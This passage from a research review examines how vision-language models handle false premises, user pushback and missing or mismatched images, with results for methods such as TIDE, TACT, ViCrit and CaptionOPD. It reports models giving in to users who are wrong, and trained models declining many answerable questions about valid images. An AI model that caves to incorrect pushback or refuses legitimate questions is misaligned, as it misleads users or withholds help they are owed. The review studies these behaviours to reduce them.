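| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |

Grok gave in less than a third as often when the user disagreed after its answer as when the user's opinion was in the question, while Claude gave in more often. A test with opinions in the question would therefore be a poor guide to how either model handles pushback. Islam and colleagues only tested users who were wrong, so Grok's low rate in the second turn could mean either that it checks claims well or that it rarely changes its answers.

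Plainly stating the wrong answer was the most effective kind of pressure on average, succeeding 57.9% of the time when it came with the question. Expressing strong confidence in the wrong answer was the least effective kind on four of the five models. Training data that contains only forceful or elaborate objections could therefore leave out the kind that misleads models most.

A model's reasoning often goes wrong under pressure. Islam and colleagues took maths questions on which a model had given in, replaced its reasoning with what it had written without pressure, and let it answer again. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases. Reflective tuning could have the same problem, because the user's opinion is already in the conversation when the model starts to describe the image.

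## From false questions to missing or wrong images

In the experiments so far, the image was fine and the question or the user was wrong. But the image can also be wrong or missing. Someone may ask a sensible question but attach the wrong photograph, or an upload may fail and leave the model with a black rectangle. A model that had learned to compare text with images should flag these problems too.

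*MIRAGE* (2026) introduced the term "mirage" for the picture that a model seems to imagine when it answers a visual question without an image. This differs from hallucination, in which a model adds false details when describing a real picture. Most of the models tested confidently answered 90% to 100% of a set of visual questions after the images were removed.

In a subtler version, the image is present but the model answers from the question alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests for this by asking each question with and without its image and comparing the answers. The test is only rough, because a question with an obvious answer will get the same response both ways.

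A question sent with the wrong image usually also has a false premise. "What make is the bicycle?" assumes there is a bicycle, and a photograph of a beach may not contain one. Training models to correct questions about absent objects therefore has a fair chance of helping. The main difference is that the wording doesn't suggest a trick, because someone wrote the question in good faith about a real picture.

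### Four images for each question

Ahmed and colleagues tested this while developing a training method called TIDE. They show each training question with four images:

| Image | Example for a question about a chest X-ray | Response to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The X-ray the question is about | The answer |
| Blank | A black image | A sentence declining because the image is blank |
| Wrong, same domain | Another patient's X-ray | A sentence declining because the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
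| Wrong, other domain | A scanned invoice | The same sentence as for the other wrong image |

The 3,000 training questions come from ten domains, including X-rays, pathology slides, documents, street signs and video frames. With four images each, they make 12,000 examples.

TIDE keeps the question the same and changes the image, so a model that reads only the question cannot tell whether to answer or decline. In LRV-Instruction, only the questions change, so a model can learn to object to certain phrasings without using the image.

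The earlier argument about the training loss makes this more precise. On ordinary data, ignoring the image costs a model only *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*), the information that the image adds about the answer, which can be close to zero. With TIDE's data, a model that ignores the image can do no better than put a quarter of its probability on answering, a quarter on the blank message and half on the mismatch message. If *T* is the response to learn and the image always settles which kind applies, the cost in bits becomes

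$$I(T;V \mid Q) = 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\, I(A;V \mid Q).$$

So even when the question gives the answer away completely, ignoring the image costs 1.5 bits per example.

The full method has an earlier stage that trains the projector to match questions with the right images. On its own, that stage raised the share of mirages in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 73%. The comparisons below with other training data use only the four-image stage.

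GPT-5.5 judges each response using a caption of the image the model received. When the image is missing or wrong, a response counts as a mirage unless it acknowledges the problem or, for a wrong image, describes what that image shows. On 420 responses that humans also labeled, the judge flagged 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the responses it flagged were mirages. The mirage rates below are therefore probably too high, although the five models checked ranked in the same order under the human labels.

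### False-premise training did not carry over

To test false-premise training, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, half with true instructions and half with false ones. They then tested it on 500 new questions, pairing each with all four kinds of image. The table gives the results as percentages. A false abstention is a refusal to answer a question about a valid image.

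| Training examples | Mirages, all bad images | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | False abstentions | Correct on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Valid images only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9 | 82.2 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 1.4 | 54.0 |
| Generic refusals | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 | 56.8 |
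| All four images | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 51.8 |

After training on LRV-Instruction, the model answered more bad-image questions as if the image were valid, an increase of 29.2 points (95% interval 26.1 to 32.3). The gap between this model and the one trained on all four images was 67.8 points (64.8 to 70.7). These intervals account for chance in the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, and there was only one run on LRV-Instruction. Ahmed and colleagues also caution that Liu and colleagues published the data with different base models.

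They conclude that training a model to reject false questions about good images doesn't teach it to refuse sound questions about bad ones. The result counts against broad transfer, but it needs to be read alongside the row for valid images, where fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers, with no refusals, raised the mirage rate to 96.4%. The model trained on LRV-Instruction had a rate 22 points lower than that. The false instructions may therefore have helped a little, while the fine-tuning itself increased the mirage rate.

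Short answers probably explain much of that damage. The typical answer in the ordinary data is three tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which is too short to say that the image is black. When Ahmed and colleagues told the untrained model to answer directly and not explain, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. The baseline isn't a perfect match for LRV-Instruction, which has different questions and longer answers. A model trained only on LRV-Instruction's true instructions would be a better baseline.

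It is also unclear how well the model learned LRV-Instruction's own task, because Ahmed and colleagues don't report whether it got better at rejecting false premises about valid images. The training recipe draws only about 3,200 examples from the dataset, so the model would have seen roughly 1,600 false instructions. If it didn't improve on that task, it had little to transfer to missing or wrong images.

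### Generic refusals and wording

Ahmed and colleagues used the generic refusals to test whether TIDE works only because it teaches a model to produce refusal sentences. They kept the valid images and paired them with questions that no picture can answer, such as who took it or what happened afterwards, using 36 templates. The resulting model still produced mirages for 77.3% of the bad images, 71.2 points more than the model trained on all four (95% interval 68.3 to 74.1). In two further training runs, the rate was about 80%.

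Ahmed and colleagues write that the model's refusals had come to depend on the wording of the question. As evidence, they report that it declined around 60% of bad-image questions about documents and street text, which resemble the templates, but at most 5% in the other seven domains.

Wording alone can't explain the refusals, though, because the model declined only two of 500 (0.4%) when the test asked the same questions about valid images. Refusal seems to have required both a familiar kind of question and an image that didn't fit it. This is a narrow form of transfer, limited to three domains.

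In other variations, the exact wording of TIDE's refusals mattered little. Using the same refusal sentence for all three kinds of bad image gave a mirage rate of 5.5%.

### Transfer between kinds of bad image

Ahmed and colleagues also trained the model on some kinds of bad image and tested it on the others, much like the train-by-test grid for claim types. They included valid images in the training data for every version.

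| Bad images in training | Mirages, blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong, same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Wrong, other domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |

Training on blank images solved the problem for blank images but barely helped with wrong ones, apparently because the model had learned only to detect a black image. Training on wrong images from the same domain transferred very well to wrong images from other domains, but transfer in the other direction was only about half as good. This makes sense, because a model that can tell when it has been given the wrong X-ray can usually also tell when it has been given an invoice instead of an X-ray.

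However, the wrong images don't have to be chosen carefully. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced both kinds with random training images, mostly from other domains, the mirage rate was 5.8%. In two more runs, random images did worse than chosen ones by less than two points.

Transfer was similarly uneven in an older experiment. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made multiple-choice questions about images unsolvable in three ways. They removed the correct option, replaced all the options with those of another question, or replaced the image. They then tuned versions of LLaVA-NeXT-34B to withhold an answer when a question was unsolvable, training each version on ordinary questions and one kind of unsolvable question. The table gives the percentage of unsolvable questions each version handled correctly.

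| Trained on | Correct option missing | Unrelated options | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option missing | 73.9 | 96.4 | 63.8 |
| Unrelated options | 46.7 | 96.1 | 32.0 |
| Wrong image | 55.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 |

Every version of the model could spot unrelated options, which are obviously wrong. Otherwise, each version did much better on the kind of question it had been trained on. Miyai and colleagues concluded that missing options and wrong images each need their own training data, and they left unrelated options out of their final training mix.

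Their stricter score, which also requires a correct answer to the ordinary version of each question, suggests that narrow training can do harm. The untuned model scored 53.4% on wrong images. Training on missing options barely changed this (51.7%), but training on unrelated options halved it to 26.7%. As with Qwen and ordinary questions, fine-tuning seems to have removed some of the caution the model already had.

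The untuned model scored 72.5% when told what to do about an irrelevant image, slightly higher than the 70.2% from tuning on the final mix. So the model could already recognise most of the mismatches and mainly needed an instruction to mention them. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Dr. No* (2026).

### New domains, new images and the cost

Ahmed and colleagues applied the full two-stage method to ten base models, some of them more than once, for 15 training runs in total. The untrained models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the bad images, and the trained ones for 3% to 18%. Averaged over four runs, these are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

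| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong images from the same domain, and some of these cases are debatable. For example, a question about whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart can also be answered from another patient's X-ray, and the model has no way to detect that it was given the wrong one. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to such images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

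The trained models also decline more questions about valid images, and the amount varies widely between runs. Qwen's false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. One run of InternVL3-8B reduced mirages to 2.9% but declined 44% of the valid questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 53% to 36%.

Much of that variation comes from differences in the models' threshold for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the score of the token that begins a refusal, which makes a model more or less likely to decline without changing anything else. Before the adjustment, two Qwen runs had mirage rates 8.1 points apart. When the runs were adjusted to have the same rate of false abstentions, the gap was at most 2.7 points.

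Even so, training improved the model's ability to tell bad images from valid ones, as well as lowering its threshold for declining. A rough comparison is possible with a simpler judge, which is given only the response and checks whether it expresses uncertainty. By this measure, the model trained on all four images declined 93.6% of bad images and 22.2% of valid ones, while the untrained model declined 25.9% and 8.8%. If declining a bad image is a hit and declining a valid one is a false alarm, *d′* rose from about 0.7 to 2.3.

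The skill carried over to new subject matter. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen ten times with the four-image stage, leaving out one domain each time, and tested each version on the missing domain. The average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 45.0% for the untrained model and 8.5% for the full method trained on all ten domains. But the models were sometimes overcautious about unfamiliar material. The version trained without pathology slides declined 59% of the valid questions about them.

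MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions selected because answering them requires the image, is a more independent test. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to 1,028 of its questions. The full method reduced mirages from 38.0% to 5.2%, a difference of 32.8 points with a 95% interval of 31.3 to 34.2. Accuracy on the valid images stayed about the same (56.3% before, 56.7% after), and false abstentions rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. This may understate the usual increase in false abstentions, because they used the Qwen run that had the fewest on the main test.

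The kinds of bad image in MMStar were the same as in training, so this result shows transfer only to new questions and pictures. There is a little evidence about new kinds of bad input. When Ahmed and colleagues heavily blurred valid images, the share of questions declined rose from 22% to 75% for the model trained on all four images, and from 10% to 27% for the untrained model. The full method also made the model decline 45% of 178 questions that came with no image, none of which it had declined before. Some of those questions may have been answerable from general knowledge, so not every refusal was necessarily an improvement.

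### The reverse direction

Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether TIDE helps a model correct false premises about valid images. Their closest test was HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 yes-or-no questions, many of them about optical illusions or edited figures. The images are valid, but the right answer often depends on a detail that contradicts expectations.

TIDE did not help on HallusionBench. Under the benchmark's official grading by GPT-4, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, with a 95% interval for the change of −3.0 to +4.3 points. Under a simpler method that only looks for "yes" or "no" in the response, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 65.7%, mostly on edited images. By that method, the models trained with the four-image stage also answered "yes" to between 55% and 67% of the questions with images, compared with 30% for the untrained model, when the correct share was 43%.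 If anything, they had become more willing to agree with false claims about a picture. However, the official grading doesn't confirm the loss of accuracy, and all these results come from a single run.

TIDE's training data gives good reason to expect little transfer in this direction. Every valid image in the data is paired with a sound question, which the model learns to answer. No image fits its question except for one wrong detail. The model can get most training examples right by checking only roughly whether the image suits the question.

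A comparison with a much simpler method supports this. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text and an image match, can screen questions before an untrained Qwen answers them. With a suitable cut-off, this reduced mirages to 6.0% with 25.8% false abstentions, about as good as the 6.1% and 22.2% from training on all four images. Qwen answered fewer valid questions correctly this way (38% instead of 52%), and on most of the other base models the full method produced fewer mirages than screening at the same rate of false abstentions. Still, a single matching score for the whole picture works well on this test, and such a score would hardly change if a question about two people at a café table mentioned three.

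TIDE is more likely to help with absent objects, because a wrong image usually lacks the thing the question is about. CP-Bench could test that, and FINER could then show whether any gain extends to wrong attributes and relations.

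## Whether a general habit of checking can be trained

A model with a general habit of checking should catch kinds of errors it never saw in training. No study has tested this with the full train-by-test grid, but four experiments test it indirectly. One tests models on misleading pictures unlike those in training, one trains on text and tests on images, one trains models to find errors in captions, and one trains on descriptions instead of questions.

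### A shared signal for mismatches

A general habit of checking should be easier to train if models already represent different kinds of mismatch similarly. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in LLaVA-1.5. They made pairs of pictures that differed only in subject, action or object, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. LLaVA correctly answered 95.2% of the yes-or-no questions whose answer was "yes", but 48.0% of those whose answer was "no". It got 88.6% right when the question didn't suggest an answer ("What is the dog lying on?"), so it could usually identify what the picture showed.

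Some neurons in the model responded differently depending on whether a word matched the picture, largely regardless of the word. When Kim and colleagues switched off 900 of these neurons, correct "no" answers fell from 48.0% to 41.5%. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. However, doubling the activity of the 900 neurons raised correct "no" answers only to 50.5%. The researchers also chose and tested the neurons on the same set of questions.

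Other evidence suggests that the mechanism is only partly shared. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used POPE's existence questions to find the parts of five models that produce false answers, and then intervened on them. On AMBER, existence errors fell in four of the models, and relation errors fell by 36% to 47% in three. Attribute errors didn't follow this pattern, which suggests that they come from partly separate circuits. In FINER, by contrast, training on objects helped with attributes more reliably than with relations, so the overlap between claim types may depend on the model and on how researchers change it.

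### Misleading associations in pictures

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain on unfamiliar errors. Its benchmark covers 124 misleading associations. For example, a model may label a walking person as skiing because they are carrying ski poles, or label the weather as rainy because someone has an umbrella.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading association. An image generator then drew each scene ten times with the misleading feature and ten times without it. They kept a question only if the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

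This gave them two training sets, one with the original picture for each association and the other with the ten generated pictures that include the misleading feature. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 70% of the associations and tested it on another 20%, repeating this with five different splits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The numbers of training examples follow from the size of the splits.

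| Training set | Training examples | Unseen associations, original pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original pictures | about 87 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures | about 870 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | about 870 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | about 1,740 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The gain from the original pictures is weak evidence. The rise from 35.2% to 45.6% is 13 more correct answers out of 125, with about 25 test questions in each split. Random guessing would score 40.7%. Telling the untrained model to watch for misleading features worked about as well, raising its accuracy on all 124 original pictures from 37.9% to 51.6%.

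The generated pictures probably did better because there were ten times as many, showing each association in ten different scenes. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the same number of ordinary questions didn't help. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and replaced more of the ordinary questions with misleading associations. Accuracy on unseen associations rose, which suggests that variety matters. Training on one generated picture per association would show whether the generated pictures are also better examples individually.

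Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid shortcuts and pay attention to the whole scene. But the tempting answer is wrong in every training example, so the model could instead have learned to identify the tempting answer and choose another.

That strategy would work very well on this test. A chance score of 40.7% is what 78 questions with two options and 46 with four would give. If the questions do have this mix, a model that always ruled out the tempting answer and guessed among the rest would score

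$$\frac{78 \times 1 + 46 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{124} \approx 75\%,$$

close to the 78.4% that the trained model achieved. The strategy would also do badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and the trained model's accuracy on those fell by 14 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training recovered about half of that loss but gave up some of the gain.

A better control would use pictures in which the tempting answer is correct, such as someone holding an umbrella in the rain. A model that examines the whole scene would get both umbrella pictures right, while one that just avoids the tempting answer would get the rainy one wrong. The generated pictures without the misleading feature can't distinguish these models, because removing the feature doesn't change the right answer.

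The test also holds out individual associations rather than whole categories of them. About 70% of the associations involve either objects that often appear together or something that dominates the picture, so most unseen associations were similar to ones in training. Only two of the 124 concern spatial relations.

Even if the model did learn to examine the whole scene, it must also contradict the user to reject a false claim. In SpuriVerse, the misleading element is in the picture and the correct answer is among the options, so the model never has to object to a user's assumption. In terms of the earlier estimate, the training could raise *p*, the share of mismatches a model detects, without changing *m*, the share of those it mentions.

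### Training on text and testing on images

A model can also detect something unusual in an image and still give the usual answer. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, tried to correct this without training on images. Their method, TACT, changes only the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B and leaves the image encoder and projector unchanged.

TACT's training data starts with facts the model has already learned, such as that strawberries are red. A language model replaces the usual value with an unusual one and writes a description of the resulting scene, which is used in place of an image. In one example, the text describes a blue American football, and the model must judge whether the statement "The American football on the tabletop is brown" is true. Other questions ask the model to choose between two captions or among four answers.

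The training therefore includes false claims, but they are about scenes described in text, and the model judges them directly. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that follows the description. Preference training then favours such reasoning over reasoning that relies on common sense instead.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on images before and after training.

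| Test | What the images show | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDH-Bench, multiple choice | Unusual counts, relations and attributes | 54.7 | 67.3 |
| CDH-Bench, yes or no | Unusual counts, relations and attributes | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| CAIT | Reversed roles, such as a rabbit dragging a tiger | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| VLind-Bench | Unusual scenes, such as swans in a desert | 75.7 | 86.1 |
| CDH-Bench, ordinary images | Scenes that fit common sense | 94.2 | 94.0 |
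| VLind-Bench, ordinary images | Scenes that fit common sense | 91.6 | 91.9 |

Accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points on the unusual images and hardly changed on the ordinary ones, so the model didn't simply learn to choose the strangest answer or to say "no" more often. The gains also can't come from better image encoding, because the training didn't change the image encoder.

CDH-Bench covers counts, relations and attributes, but Ling and colleagues publish only combined scores, so we can't tell how much each claim type improved. The clearest result for a single type is on CAIT, which tests claims about who is doing what to whom. CAIT had the largest gain, and the training data contained more examples of this type of claim than of any other.

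Ling and colleagues included all of these types in training. Of the 7,830 training examples, 233 concern counts, 534 spatial arrangements and 64 colours. The researchers excluded objects and other entities that appear in the tests, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering a particular example. The study therefore tests transfer from text to images and to new subjects, but with familiar types of conflict.

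The question formats also appeared in training. CAIT uses the same wording as the two-caption training questions, "Which option better describes the image?", and VLind-Bench uses true-or-false judgements. Some of the gain could come from practising these formats, or from imitating the reasoning of Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model that supplied answers to the hardest training questions. Training another copy on ordinary scenes, with the same formats and the same larger model, would measure these effects.

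Testing transfer between claim types would be almost as simple. Researchers could train the model without the 233 count examples and report its results on the CDH-Bench count questions separately. If the model still improved on those questions, it would have learned something about following evidence without practicing on false counts.

Trusting the image over memory may also be a different habit from trusting it over the user. Testing TACT on false claims that don't conflict with memory, such as a wrong number of people at a café table, and on matching true claims would show whether the model checks claims more generally. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because accuracy on HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and edited figures, was 74.8% before training and 74.6% after.

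### Searching a caption for an error

Another approach is to train the model directly on comparing text with an image. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses captions of about 200 words, each with one detail changed by GPT-4. The model has to find the altered phrase, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its answer matches. The altered details include objects, attributes, counts, spatial relations and text in the image.

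After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved on tests that look quite different from the training task. Its score rose from 35.2% to 40.1% on MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, and from 45.5% to 49.4% on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned to check text against visual evidence.

The gains could have another explanation, though. Maths and chart questions usually contain no false claim to reject, and a model that had only become better at seeing small details would also improve on them. During training, the model is also told that every caption contains an error, so it practises finding the error but not deciding whether there is one.

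Including unaltered captions, with "no error" as the right answer, would train a model to decide whether a caption contains an error and make it possible to measure false alarms. Leaving one type of error out of training would then test whether the model can also correct errors of that type. The published training includes all the main types, so it doesn't test this.

### Descriptions instead of questions

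*Describe, Don't Ask* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that training data may not need any false premises. Ordinary questions can teach a model to assume that whatever the user mentions is in the image, but requests for descriptions that name no particular object don't.

Their method, CaptionOPD, trains a model to see small details in a full image as well as it sees them in a close-up:

1. A red box marks one region of the image, and the model describes what is inside it.
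2. A second copy of the model receives a close-up of the region and gives its own probabilities for each word of the description.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second copy's.

Earlier versions of this approach used a question about an object in each region. CaptionOPD uses the same 6,241 regions but replaces the questions with eleven general prompts, such as requests for an overall description, the colour of a small part, a count or any visible text.

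Three of the prompts let the model answer "none", for example if the object has no text on it. This gives the model some practice in reporting that something is absent, even though no user has claimed it is there.

The evidence on false premises is nine examples, with no overall rate. In three of them, the user asks about a bicycle that is really a scooter, a dog that is really a figurine, or oranges that are really strawberries. CaptionOPD identifies the actual object and rejects the premise, while three models trained on questions accept it.

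The other six come from an appendix. Five ask how many of something there are when the answer is zero, and one asks which side of a parallelogram is dashed when none is. Three of the six are multiple-choice and include a suitable answer, such as "0 birds", so the model doesn't have to produce a correction itself. None of the nine gives a wrong number for objects that are present.

Shen and colleagues also chose appendix examples that favour CaptionOPD, since all five question-trained models they compared it with answered them incorrectly. With enough questions to choose from, they could find a few such examples even if the methods were about equally good overall.

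The examples also leave out the untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, which might already reject all nine premises. In that case, training on descriptions only preserved a habit that training on questions damaged. This is plausible because Ahmed and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary questions made a model far more likely to answer questions about missing or wrong images. Preserving the habit would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that training on descriptions can teach it.

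Better perception is another possible explanation. CaptionOPD raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score on eight tests of fine detail from 61.1 to 71.6. A model that can clearly see a scooter is more likely to notice that it isn't a bicycle, even if it is no more willing to correct the user. However, the best question-trained model reached 69.5 and still accepted the false premises in the examples. If those examples are typical, better perception alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

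A larger test could separate these explanations by giving the untrained, question-trained and description-trained models the same true and false premises. The test should use only facts that all three models get right when asked directly, to control for perception. If the description-trained model distinguished true premises from false ones better than the untrained model, it would have learned something about using an image to judge a claim. If it only matched the untrained model while the question-trained model did worse, training on descriptions would only have avoided the damage done by training on questions. Repeating the training without the prompts that allow "none" as an answer would show whether practice in reporting absence accounts for any improvement.
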